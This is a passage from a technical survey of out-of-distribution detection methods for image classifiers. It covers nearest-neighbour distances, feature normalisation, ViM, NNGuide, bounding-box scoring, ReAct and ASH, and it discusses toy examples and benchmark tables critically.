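A small k makes the estimate depend on a few stored vectors, while a large k averages over a region wide enough to blur real differences. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. An ImageNet class has about 1,200 training images, so a ball that reaches the 1,000th neighbour contains nearly as many images as a whole class.

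### What the theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding rₖ gives the same decisions as thresholding an estimated probability that the input is ID. They assume that test inputs are a mixture of ID and OOD data, and that the OOD data are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low. They then put the nearest-neighbour density estimate into Bayes' rule, and the resulting estimate of the probability of being ID falls as rₖ grows.

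Both assumptions matter less than the fact that the density is estimated. The theorem doesn't bound the detector's error rate, which depends on how close the estimate is to the true density. A result that Sun and colleagues cite relates the expected error to two terms, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and 1/√k, where n is the number of training images and m is the number of features. For ImageNet with k = 1,000 and m = 2,048, the first term is about 0.997, and halving it would take 2²⁰⁴⁷ times as many training images. The bound is therefore only informative if the features lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The assumption that OOD data is evenly spread is as doubtful here as in the theorem for the nearest-class distance.

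### The two-class example

Suppose the stored set for the toy network contains only the two class means, and k = 1. Every input except the ambiguous one has the class A mean as its nearest neighbour:

| Input | Features at unit length | Distance to nearest neighbour | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (0.93, 0.35, 0.12) | 0 | 0 |
| Half-length | (0.93, 0.35, 0.12) | 0 | 19.25 |
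| Off-axis | (0.85, 0.32, 0.42) | 0.320 | 36 |
| Weak | (0.98, 0, 0.20) | 0.361 | 18 |
| Ambiguous | (0.70, 0.70, 0.13) | 0.420 | 12.5 |

With nearest neighbours, the off-axis input scores as more familiar than the weak and ambiguous ones, whereas it was the least familiar under Mahalanobis distance. Euclidean distance gives the third feature no extra weight, even though that feature rarely varies in the training data.

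The two stand-ins exaggerate this loss. After normalisation, class A's training examples spread almost twice as far towards the ambiguous input as towards the off-axis one, so a stored set of individual examples would probably contain closer neighbours for the ambiguous input. In this way, KNN can follow the shape of a class without a covariance matrix, including shapes that no covariance matrix describes.

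In a real network, an ambiguous image of a known class can still be far from the stored examples. Training pushes the classes apart and leaves few examples between them, so an image that falls there has its k-th nearest neighbour in one of the surrounding clusters. The breakdown by Krumpl and colleagues shows a moderate effect of this kind, with KNN doing worse on misclassified ID images than on correctly classified ones.

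### How much normalisation matters

Sun and colleagues report that normalising the features lowered the mean FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05%, to 38.47%. Without normalisation, the detector must therefore have accepted about 99% of the OOD images.

This is because ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images on this network, and long vectors can be far apart even when their directions are similar. Two vectors of length 10 with an angle of 60° between them are 10 apart. A vector of length 5 and a vector of length 10 with an angle of 70° between them are only 9.5 apart. When all the vectors are scaled to unit length, the first pair is 1.00 apart and the second is 1.15 apart, so the order is reversed.

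This test used a network trained with a contrastive loss, and normalisation may help much less on ordinary networks. Müller and Hein's results for the Mahalanobis score suggest this, since normalisation helped their contrastively trained ResNet-50 but not their ordinary one.

Normalisation discards any information about novelty contained in the feature vector's length, as it does in Mahalanobis++. One remedy is to combine neighbour distances with energy, which depends on that length.

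Normalising the features also affects how KNN scores inputs far from the training data. Scaling up an input to a ReLU network eventually makes its features grow in a nearly fixed direction, so the normalised features converge to a single point. If that point is close to the stored examples, KNN accepts the input however far it has moved, whereas the plain Mahalanobis score would eventually reject it.

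### Better score or better features?

Sun and colleagues tested KNN on networks trained with cross-entropy and on networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The table gives the mean FPR95 over five OOD sets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and over four for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the contrastive networks, the Mahalanobis column shows results for SSD+, an existing method that applies Mahalanobis distance to contrastive features.

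| Training data | Training method | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 57.67% | 38.02% | 37.94% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | – | – | 16.52% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 66.95% | 58.41% | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | – | – | 63.24% | 38.47% |

Comparing columns within a row shows the effect of the score, and comparing rows for the same dataset shows the effect of the features. On CIFAR-10, replacing Mahalanobis distance with KNN lowered the FPR95 by 8.8 points on ordinary features and 5.5 on contrastive ones. Contrastive training lowered KNN's FPR95 by 18.1 points, more than changing the score did. Some of that gain came from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100.

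On ImageNet, the choice of score made more difference than the choice of features. KNN had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance, by 32.8 points with ordinary training and 24.8 with contrastive training, while switching from ordinary to contrastive training lowered KNN's FPR95 by 16.2 points. But Mahalanobis distance was a weak baseline, since it did worse than MSP on the ordinary network.

Sun and colleagues also state that KNN with contrastive training beats the best baseline on ImageNet by 18.01 points. That baseline is ODIN on the ordinary network, with an FPR95 of 56.48%. On the same ordinary network, KNN's FPR95 is only 1.8 points better than ODIN's, and its AUROC is worse, at 84.37% against 85.41%. The FPR95 lead comes entirely from Textures, where KNN accepted 10.90% of the images and ODIN accepted 50.23%. KNN was 9 to 12 points worse on iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

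For a fixed network with ordinary training, these results support KNN strongly on textures and weakly elsewhere. KNN works much better with contrastive training, which also produces a more accurate ImageNet classifier (79.10% against 75.08%), but changing the training means the method is no longer post-hoc.

The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is less settled for vision transformers. On a ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that KNN did better, with a mean FPR95 of 38.0% against 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance did better on a ViT-B, with an AUROC of 79.04% on near-OOD and 92.60% on far-OOD data, against 74.11% and 90.81% for KNN. The two studies used different test sets and measures. Their fine-tuning may also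 differ, and fine-tuning made a large difference to the Mahalanobis score on Müller and Hein's augreg transformers.

### The case for the mean neighbour distance

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, recommend an even simpler procedure, which is to flag images whose average cosine distance to their 10 nearest neighbours is large. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin vision transformer on each of five small datasets, then tested each network on images from another of the five. These are the AUROCs for the hardest pairs:

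| Network | ID and OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mean neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 96.89% | 98.95% | 98.51% | 99.17% |
| Swin | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.70% | 91.28% | 94.85% | 95.71% |
| Swin | Roman numerals, MNIST | 90.90% | 99.53% | 87.53% | 99.57% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 92.68% | 86.98% | 93.15% | 93.90% |
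| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.64% | 69.88% | 83.44% | 80.41% |
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 73.69% | 99.65% | 99.41% | 94.50% |

The neighbour distance beat MSP in all 12 comparisons. It beat the Mahalanobis scores less consistently. On ResNet-50, it clearly lost to the relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and to both Mahalanobis versions on Fashion-MNIST. Its main attraction is that it never did badly where a competitor did well, which matters when you don't know what the OOD inputs will look like.

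Kuan and Mueller describe the method as quite stable across different numbers of neighbours. That holds for Swin, where going from 5 neighbours to 100 changed the AUROC by less than half a point. On ResNet-50, the same change lowered the AUROC by about four points on both CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They also found that appending the class probabilities to the features before measuring distances made almost no difference.

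### Memory, search and unusual training images

KNN has to store its training features while in use. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up almost 10 gigabytes in 32-bit format, whereas the Gaussian model's class means and covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes. An exact search also takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per image.

Storing only a random sample of the features removes most of this storage and computation. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet features and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, so that k remained the same fraction of the stored features. The mean FPR95 went from 54.68% to 54.32% on the ordinary network and from 38.47% to 39.18% on the contrastive one. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists other ways to reduce storage and computation, including 16-bit numbers, approximate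 search, and a variant that searches only the predicted class.

Rare classes are a harder problem. If a class has 20 training images and k is 50, the 50 nearest neighbours of any new member must include images from other classes, however ordinary the new image is. Random sampling makes this worse, since a 1% sample of a class with 100 images keeps about one. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that earlier work mostly attributes poor detection on imbalanced data to detectors mistaking rare classes for OOD. It argues that common classes contribute too, because the network gives them too large a share of the decision space.

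Wrong training labels do not directly change KNN's distances, because the formula ignores labels, but they can harm the features the network learns. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on networks trained with wrong labels and found that even a low error rate caused problems for many of them. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) applies KNN to features cleaned of label noise, but the cleaning is part of training.

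A stored image that shows none of the known classes is a more direct problem, because it makes similar OOD images score as in-distribution. One such image is enough when k = 1, but when k = 50 it takes 50 of them close together. A larger k therefore protects against stray images but makes rare classes harder to recognise.

Unusual but correctly labelled images can also distort the score. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when training images had extreme values in one feature, those values were on average closer to the values for iNaturalist images than to those for ID images. They clipped each stored feature to a range around its mean, which lowered KNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by less than six points.

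### Distances in many dimensions

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, raise a more basic objection. For random points in a space with enough dimensions, the nearest and farthest points are almost equally far away. In their example, 50,000 points are spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds 10 of the points must have sides of about 0.996, so the neighbourhood covers almost the full range of every feature.

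The example overstates the problem because real features are correlated and clustered. If all its distances were nearly equal, KNN could not reach an FPR95 of 11% on any CIFAR-10 network. A milder objection is that features irrelevant to the class add random variation to every distance, as they did in Ren and colleagues' simulation for Mahalanobis distance. This noise does the most harm when the true difference is small. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Ghosal and colleagues found that KNN had a lower FPR95 than energy on far-OOD data (18.50% against 28.40%) but a higher one on near-OOD data (58.34% against 50.64%).

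Their solution is to train the network to predict each class from a small subset of the features. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the mean FPR95 of the neighbour distance from 47.21% to 31.25% and left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. The method requires retraining, so it cannot be used on a fixed network.

### Bounding boxes instead of stored examples

Yahiaoui and colleagues try to keep KNN's flexibility without storing individual examples. Their method, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, works as follows:

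1. Divide the training images of each class into clusters. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, rounded down.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every monitored variable. These limits form a box. The variables include the normalised penultimate features and, in convolutional networks, summaries of earlier layers, such as the share of positions at which a channel is active.
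3. For a new input, count how many variables fall outside each box of the predicted class, and keep the smallest count. A second version adds up how far the variables fall outside.

Both totals are high for unfamiliar inputs, so a minus sign converts them to the convention used here. Suppose class A in the toy network has a single box, with limits of 6 to 10, 1 to 5 and 0 to 2 for the three unnormalised features. The off-axis input, (8, 3, 4), exceeds one limit by 2, and the ambiguous input, (5.5, 5.5, 1), breaks two limits by 0.5 each. The ambiguous input is therefore less familiar by the count, but the off-axis input is less familiar by the summed distance.

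A third version computes either total for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's class probabilities. This version therefore combines a feature-based score with the softmax output. Here are some of the AUROCs on ImageNet, using the count:

| Network | OOD data | KNN | Boxes of the predicted class | Boxes weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Near | 71.10% | 75.54% | 78.60% |
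| ResNet-50 | Far | 90.18% | 91.83% | 95.11% |
| ViT-B | Near | 74.11% | 81.97% | 82.33% |
| ViT-B | Far | 90.81% | 90.46% | 92.02% |
| Swin-T | Near | 71.62% | 81.31% | 83.02% |
| Swin-T | Far | 89.37% | 90.76% | 92.98% |

On convolutional networks, the boxes probably explain little of the improvement. When Yahiaoui and colleagues used only the penultimate features of their CIFAR networks, their method scored about the same as KNN. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.52% on far-OOD data and 90.04% on near-OOD data, compared with 92.96% and 90.64% for KNN. On CIFAR-100, it was 83.48% and 79.62%, compared with 82.40% and 80.18%. Adding earlier layers raised the far-OOD results by 2 to 5 points but lowered the near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 by 2 points.

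The transformer results are harder to explain that way, because the method monitors only the last encoder block in those models. The near-OOD gains of 8 to 10 points may come partly from checking only the predicted class, whereas KNN accepts neighbours from any class.

Boxes also save less memory than subsampling the training data. An ImageNet class with 1,200 images needs 34 boxes, each storing a lower and an upper limit for every feature, so the class takes 68 vectors. That is far fewer than 1,200, but the 1% sample that worked for Sun and colleagues keeps only 12. One odd training image can also stretch a box's limits, whereas a large k would prevent a single image from having such an effect in KNN. If two features always rise and fall together within a cluster, its box still accepts an input where one is high and the other low, a combination that Mahalanobis distance would penalise.

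## Can one score combine features and logits?

The energy score cannot distinguish the off-axis input from the typical one. Mahalanobis distance and KNN can, but neither uses the classifier's class weights W, so an unusual feature value counts the same whether or not it would change the prediction. ViM and NNGuide are designed to address both problems by combining the energy score with a measurement of the features.

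### Directions that the training features rarely use

Any feature vector splits into a part that affects the logits and a part that lies in the null space of W. An older score, NuSA, is the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole vector. It is 0.99 for the typical input and 0.91 for the off-axis one. Wang and colleagues tested NuSA on BiT, a 101-layer variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet. It reached an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures, compared with 86.9% for the best score computed only from logits or probabilities.

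The null space depends only on W, so ordinary training images may vary a lot within it. ViM therefore uses the training features to find a subspace that contains most of their length, then measures how much of a new feature vector falls outside it. Used alone, this residual had an AUROC of 97.7% on Textures but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, where MSP reached 87.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that the residual contains no information about which class an image resembles, while recognising an unfamiliar plant species depends on fine differences between classes.

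### From a residual to an extra logit

ViM has five steps, and the first two need only W, b and the training features:

1. Move the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With enough features, every logit is zero at this point, so z = W(h − o) and the bias disappears. With 768 features and 1,000 classes there is usually no such point, and o is the closest fit.
2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix X, and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace.
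3. For a new input, subtract from h − o its projection onto the principal subspace. The length of what remains is the residual r(x).
4. Multiply the residual by a constant β to get a virtual logit, z₀ = β r(x).
5. Add z₀ to the K real logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is

p₀ = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

A high p₀ marks an input as unfamiliar. Taking log((1 − p₀)/p₀), which falls as p₀ rises, gives an equivalent score in the usual direction:

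S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − β r(x)

The first term is the energy score at T = 1. ViM therefore ranks inputs by their energy score minus a scaled residual, and the softmax in step 5 does not change the ranking.

The constant β is the mean largest logit of the training images divided by their mean residual, so the virtual logit is on average as large as the top real logit. Without this rescaling, a small residual would hardly change the score, and a large one would outweigh the logits. Wang and colleagues multiplied β by a range of factors and found that the original value worked best overall. A different factor could improve the results on some OOD sets, but rarely on all. β equalises only the averages of the two terms, so their spreads can still be very different.

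Wang and colleagues set the subspace dimension D to 1,000 when the network has more than 1,500 features and to 512 otherwise. This leaves 1,048 residual directions in a ResNet-50 and 256 in a ViT-B. The number of classes is a natural choice for D if each class occupies roughly one direction. When there are more classes than features, Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to between a third and two thirds of the number of features. The results changed little over a wide range of D.

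ViM needs no class labels or stored examples. For a ResNet-50, it adds one matrix of about 2.1 million numbers and about as much computation as the last layer.

### ViM in the two-class example

The toy network has no bias, so the origin does not move. The three eigenvalues, divided by the number of training examples, are about 62.5, 13.5 and 0.26. With D = 2, the residual direction is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, about (−0.089, −0.089, 0.992).

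If the features are Gaussian, the training residuals average about 0.41, and the largest logit averages 8. β is therefore close to 20, which gives these results:

| Input | Residual | Virtual logit | Energy | Probability of the virtual class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.01 | 0.2 | 8.007 | 0.04% |
| Ambiguous | 0.01 | 0.2 | 6.193 | 0.3% |
| Half-length | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.079 | 1.9% |
| Weak | 0.55 | 10.9 | 5.007 | 99.7% |
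| Off-axis | 2.99 | 59.8 | 8.007 | Over 99.99% |

ViM detects the off-axis input, whose energy is as high as the typical input's. The weak input also has a residual, even though its third feature has the normal value of 1. The principal subspace passes through the origin, so it fits inputs whose third feature shrinks in proportion to the first two. The weak input's first two features sum to 5, so a third feature of about 0.45 would fit, and 1 is too high. The half-length input has almost no residual because all three of its features shrink together.

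A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would be above 99.99%, so it would accept the weak input despite its 99.7% probability and flag only the off-axis one. About 29% of the training examples have a larger residual than the weak input, and an example with an average residual and an average top logit already gets a probability of about 50%. Like MSP, this probability is useful only for ranking. Close to 100%, it is safer to rank by the difference between energy and the virtual logit, which does not saturate.

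### Results by architecture and test set

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six ImageNet networks. One of their four test sets, ImageNet-O, consists of 2,000 images selected because they fool OOD detectors. The table gives AUROCs:

| Network | OOD data | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | OpenImage-O | 84.77% | 80.58% | 83.10% | 91.54% |
| BiT | Textures | 81.09% | 97.66% | 97.33% | 98.92% |
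| BiT | iNaturalist | 84.47% | 76.76% | 85.70% | 89.30% |
| BiT | ImageNet-O | 63.59% | 81.57% | 80.37% | 83.87% |
| ViT-B | OpenImage-O | 97.11% | 92.72% | 97.48% | 97.61% |
| ViT-B | Textures | 93.39% | 92.21% | 94.24% | 95.34% |
| ViT-B | iNaturalist | 98.66% | 98.57% | 99.54% | 99.41% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-O | 90.46% | 88.23% | 92.81% | 92.55% |
| RepVGG | Mean of the four | 76.38% | 84.19% | 86.07% | 87.81% |
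| ResNet-50d | Mean of the four | 71.08% | 87.01% | 88.33% | 89.22% |
| Swin | Mean of the four | 87.77% | 92.88% | 92.16% | 94.11% |
| DeiT | Mean of the four | 72.80% | 84.15% | 85.03% | 85.25% |

ViM beats both of its parts, energy and the residual, in every row, so the two seem to provide different evidence. Its largest lead over Mahalanobis distance is on BiT with OpenImage-O, the most varied of the four sets. This matters because Wang and colleagues warn that a specialised score can easily do well on a set with a single theme, such as Textures.

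On ViT-B and DeiT, ViM's mean AUROC is only about 0.2 points higher than that of Mahalanobis distance. On DeiT, its mean FPR95 is 69.95%, worse than MSP's 66.43%. On BiT with iNaturalist, ViM also has a lower AUROC than the probability-matching score from the maximum-logit paper, which reaches 92.95%.

### New classes built from familiar features

Zhang and colleagues later tested ViM on near-OOD data as well. Here are its AUROCs beside those of energy on the same networks:

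| Training data | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, ViM | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58% | 88.68% | 91.21% | 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91% | 74.98% | 79.77% | 81.70% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 82.50% | 78.68% | 90.86% | 91.26% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.89% | 72.08% | 89.47% | 92.68% |

Subtracting the residual improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets but made near-OOD detection worse on three. On the full ImageNet task with a ResNet-50, ViM's near-OOD AUROC was also below MSP's 76.02%.

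This is probably because the network has already learned to represent most of what a similar new class contains. A donut is round, baked and brown, like a bagel, so its features can lie almost entirely inside the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues' measurements on BiT fit this explanation, although they include none of Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD sets. The mean residual was 4.65 on iNaturalist, 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on Textures, and the AUROC of the residual alone rose in the same order. Wang and colleagues list the smaller gains on low-residual data as a limitation.

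A small residual explains why ViM gains nothing on such images. Explaining why it does worse than energy also requires the residual to vary among ID images for reasons unrelated to novelty, so that subtracting it adds noise to the ranking.

The toy network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a new class has the same spread of features and residuals as class A, but its energy scores are 1.8 lower on average, as the ambiguous input's score was. Energy alone would then have an AUROC of about 90%. Subtracting 20 times the residual from the energy score would lower the AUROC to about 59%, because random differences between residuals would outweigh the difference in energy. This example exaggerates the problem because the toy network has only one residual direction. A real network has hundreds, and random variation partly averages out over them.

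### NNGuide: energy multiplied by similarity

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine energy with nearest neighbours instead. Their score, NNGuide, multiplies the energy E(x) of the input by a guidance term G(x):

S(x) = E(x) · G(x), where G(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) · cos(h, hᵢ)

Here cos(h, hᵢ) is the cosine similarity between the new features and those of a stored training image xᵢ. The sum runs over the k stored images with the largest values of E(xᵢ) · cos(h, hᵢ). Park and colleagues store a random 1% of the training features and set k to 10.

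Weighting by energy changes which neighbours contribute most to the score. A stored image with a similarity of 0.90 and an energy of 10 contributes 9, while a closer one with a similarity of 0.95 and an energy of 6 contributes 5.7. This reduces the influence of odd training images, which often have low energy. It probably also makes new images from difficult known classes harder to accept, because both they and their neighbours tend to have low energy.

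With the two class means as the stored set and k = 1, the two combined scores rank the example inputs very differently:

| Input | Energy | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8.0 | 7.8 | 64.1 |
| Off-axis | 8.0 | −51.8 | 60.8 |
| Ambiguous | 6.2 | 6.0 | 45.2 |
| Weak | 5.0 | −5.9 | 37.5 |
| Half-length | 4.1 | 4.0 | 32.7 |

NNGuide ranks the inputs in the same order as energy, except that it separates the typical and off-axis inputs, which energy scores equally. The five similarities range from 0.91 to 1, while the energies differ by a factor of two, so energy mostly determines the product, whereas the residual mostly determines the ViM score.

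Park and colleagues tested NNGuide on four ImageNet networks and one trained on CIFAR-100. These are mean AUROCs over five OOD sets:

| Network | Energy | KNN | ViM | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.80% | 90.19% | 93.00% | 92.89% |
| MobileNet | 68.85% | 75.22% | 73.59% | 81.26% |
| ViT-B | 89.01% | 87.62% | 91.04% | 92.14% |
| RegNet | 93.08% | 91.96% | 94.89% | 95.89% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 85.47% | 84.17% | 77.70% | 86.39% |

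NNGuide improves on energy and KNN on every network, but the gain over energy on CIFAR-100 is under one point. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to poor features and logits, since NNGuide depends on both. The improvement on MobileNet is large, but much of it made up for an unusually bad energy score, since MSP alone reached 79.46%.

The ImageNet tests provide little evidence about near-OOD detection. They include neither SSB-hard nor NINCO, and two of the five sets come from the scene collections SUN and Places. Wang and colleagues found that many images in the versions of these collections commonly used with ImageNet can't be distinguished from ID images. When Park and colleagues replaced the ID test images with ImageNet-V2, NNGuide's AUROC fell by one to two points on each network, about as much as ViM's.

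Their further tests on ResNet-50 show where the improvement comes from:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01% | 90.80% |
| KNN | 42.73% | 90.19% |
| Energy multiplied by the ordinary KNN similarity | 33.53% | 92.17% |
| NNGuide without energy weights on the neighbours | 36.23% | 91.81% |
| Guidance term alone | 30.31% | 91.58% |
| Full NNGuide | 27.81% | 92.89% |

Simply multiplying the two scores gave about half of NNGuide's reduction in FPR95 relative to energy, and about two thirds of its gain in AUROC. Adding them worked about as well. Taking the larger or the smaller of the two almost exactly reproduced the results of one score alone, presumably because the scores are on different scales. The guidance term alone did surprisingly well, even though it doesn't use the new image's own energy.

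Guiding ViM in the same way added little, which suggests that the residual and the neighbours provide overlapping evidence. Which of them works better may depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found NNGuide repeatedly among the best scores on a convolutional network, while ViM and other residual scores were more often among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers. They link this to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather around a single point aligned with the classifier's weights. This tendency was much weaker in the transformers. But their OOD sets were scenes, house numbers and textures, so we can learn little from even their "near" group about classes as similar as donuts and bagels. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, NNGuide had one of the best average ranks over 56 ResNet-50 networks, and misclassified ID images affected it less than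 they affected scores based only on the network's output.

### Blank images and distant inputs

ViM can accept a blank image that energy alone would reject. Such an image tends to have a short feature vector, which puts it near the shifted origin o. If every logit is zero at o, the energy there is log K, or 6.9 for ImageNet, and the residual is zero, so the ViM score is also 6.9. β makes the average virtual logit of the training images equal their average top logit. Their average ViM score is therefore the average difference between energy and the top logit, which can't exceed log K. A feature vector at o scores at least as high as this average, so any ordinary threshold accepts it. NNGuide ignores feature length when it compares directions, but it avoids this problem because it also multiplies by the energy, which is low for a blank image.

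The reverse is true for inputs far from the training data. When an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, the virtual logit and the top real logit each eventually grow at a constant rate. ViM rejects the input if the virtual logit grows faster, which depends on the input's direction. In NNGuide, the similarities settle at fixed values while the energy usually keeps growing. If the guidance term settles above zero, the score then grows without limit and the detector accepts the input.

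Park and colleagues claim that their score is guaranteed to be low far from the stored features. Their proof requires the normalised features to be at least 2 away from every stored vector. Two vectors of length one are 2 apart only if they point in exactly opposite directions, so the requirement can't be met if any two stored vectors differ in direction. On a ResNet, the penultimate features are never negative, so the similarities can't be negative either. The neighbours can lower a distant input's score, but they don't remove energy's tendency to accept it.

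## Why can altering activations at test time help, and when does it hurt?

ViM and NNGuide add a second measurement to the energy score. Activation shaping keeps the energy formula but changes the penultimate features h before the last layer turns them into logits. Each number in h is called an activation, and each position a unit.

The idea goes back to *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which compared the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on iNaturalist plant images. The averages were nearly the same across units for the ImageNet photographs but varied widely for the plants, with very high averages in a few units. Since a logit is a weighted sum of activations, a few very large ones can give a high energy score to an image that matches no class.

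### ReAct: clipping the largest activations

ReAct replaces every activation above a limit c with c itself:

h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

The last layer then computes the logits from h̄, and the energy score follows as usual. The limit is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th, which was 1.0 on their ResNet-50. These are the results on ImageNet:

| OOD test set | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
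|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 89.95% | 96.22% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 85.89% | 94.20% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 82.86% | 91.58% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 85.99% | 89.80% |
| Mean | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |

The gain is much smaller on Textures than elsewhere. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its own shaping step is similarly weak on Textures, and adds a distance score to compensate.

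The clipping limit has to suit the network. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowered the mean FPR95 only to 44.57%, and clipping at the 65th raised it to 74.62%, worse than no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using Gaussian noise images as OOD validation data, so they needed no photographs of new classes. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this by predicting the class from the original features and using the clipped ones only for the OOD score.

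Clipping also sets an upper limit on the energy score of inputs far from the training data, because no activation can exceed c. That limit may still be well above the threshold.

### Where the outsized activations come from

Sun and colleagues trace them partly to batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps activations in a steady range. For each unit, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both measured on the training data, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images, but averages 4 on photographs of unfamiliar plants. That average is 4 standard deviations above the training mean, and later layers rarely received values that extreme in training.

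To test this explanation, they computed the means and standard deviations from a batch of OOD images instead. The activations became about as even as those of ImageNet images, and the mean AUROC of energy over the four test sets rose from 86.2% to 97.1%. A detector in use can't do this, because it would have to know in advance which images are OOD. The result may also overstate the role of batch normalisation, because the network now processes ID and OOD images differently, and that difference alone could help separate their scores.

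Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that use GroupNorm or WeightNorm instead. GroupNorm computes its statistics from each image separately, and WeightNorm normalises the weights rather than the activations. ReAct lowered the mean FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with GroupNorm and from 50.34% to 26.80% with WeightNorm.

Their theory assumes the uneven activations and calculates how clipping changes them. It models ID activations as a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. OOD activations have a wider spread and a longer tail of high values. With a peak at 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a clipping limit of 1, the formula gives an average reduction of 0.04 for ID activations. Doubling the spread raises the reduction to 0.20, and a moderate skew at the original spread raises it to 0.14.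 Clipping therefore reduces OOD activations more than ID activations on average.

The step from activations to logits is less secure because the proof assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every weight achieves this without changing any probability. But it does change the energy score, because it shifts all the logits by an amount that depends on the input. Without the adjustment, networks trained with weight decay may not meet the condition, since weight decay pulls the sum of W's rows towards zero. If that sum is zero, at least one class's weights must sum to zero or less. Sun and colleagues note that their experiments did not need the condition, so the detection results are a stronger argument for ReAct than the proof.

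### ASH: removing most of the activations

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the largest activations and removed the rest. Their method, ASH, finds a chosen percentile of the input's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. It comes in three variants:

- ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged.
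- ASH-B gives them all the same value, the original sum of the activations divided by the number that remain.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(sum of all the original activations / sum of those that remain).

Another method from the same period, DICE, prunes weights instead of activations and keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to the logits. On the same ResNet-50 and the same four test sets, the methods compare as follows:

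| Method | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ASH-P | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| DICE | 34.75% | 90.77% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| ASH-B | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S | 22.80% | 95.12% |

ASH-S removed 90% of the activations in this test, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 74.98%. In another experiment, Djurisic and colleagues removed 65% of the activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The AUROC was 90.80%, higher than the energy score achieved on the intact features. Knowing which units respond most strongly is apparently enough to detect many unfamiliar images on this network.

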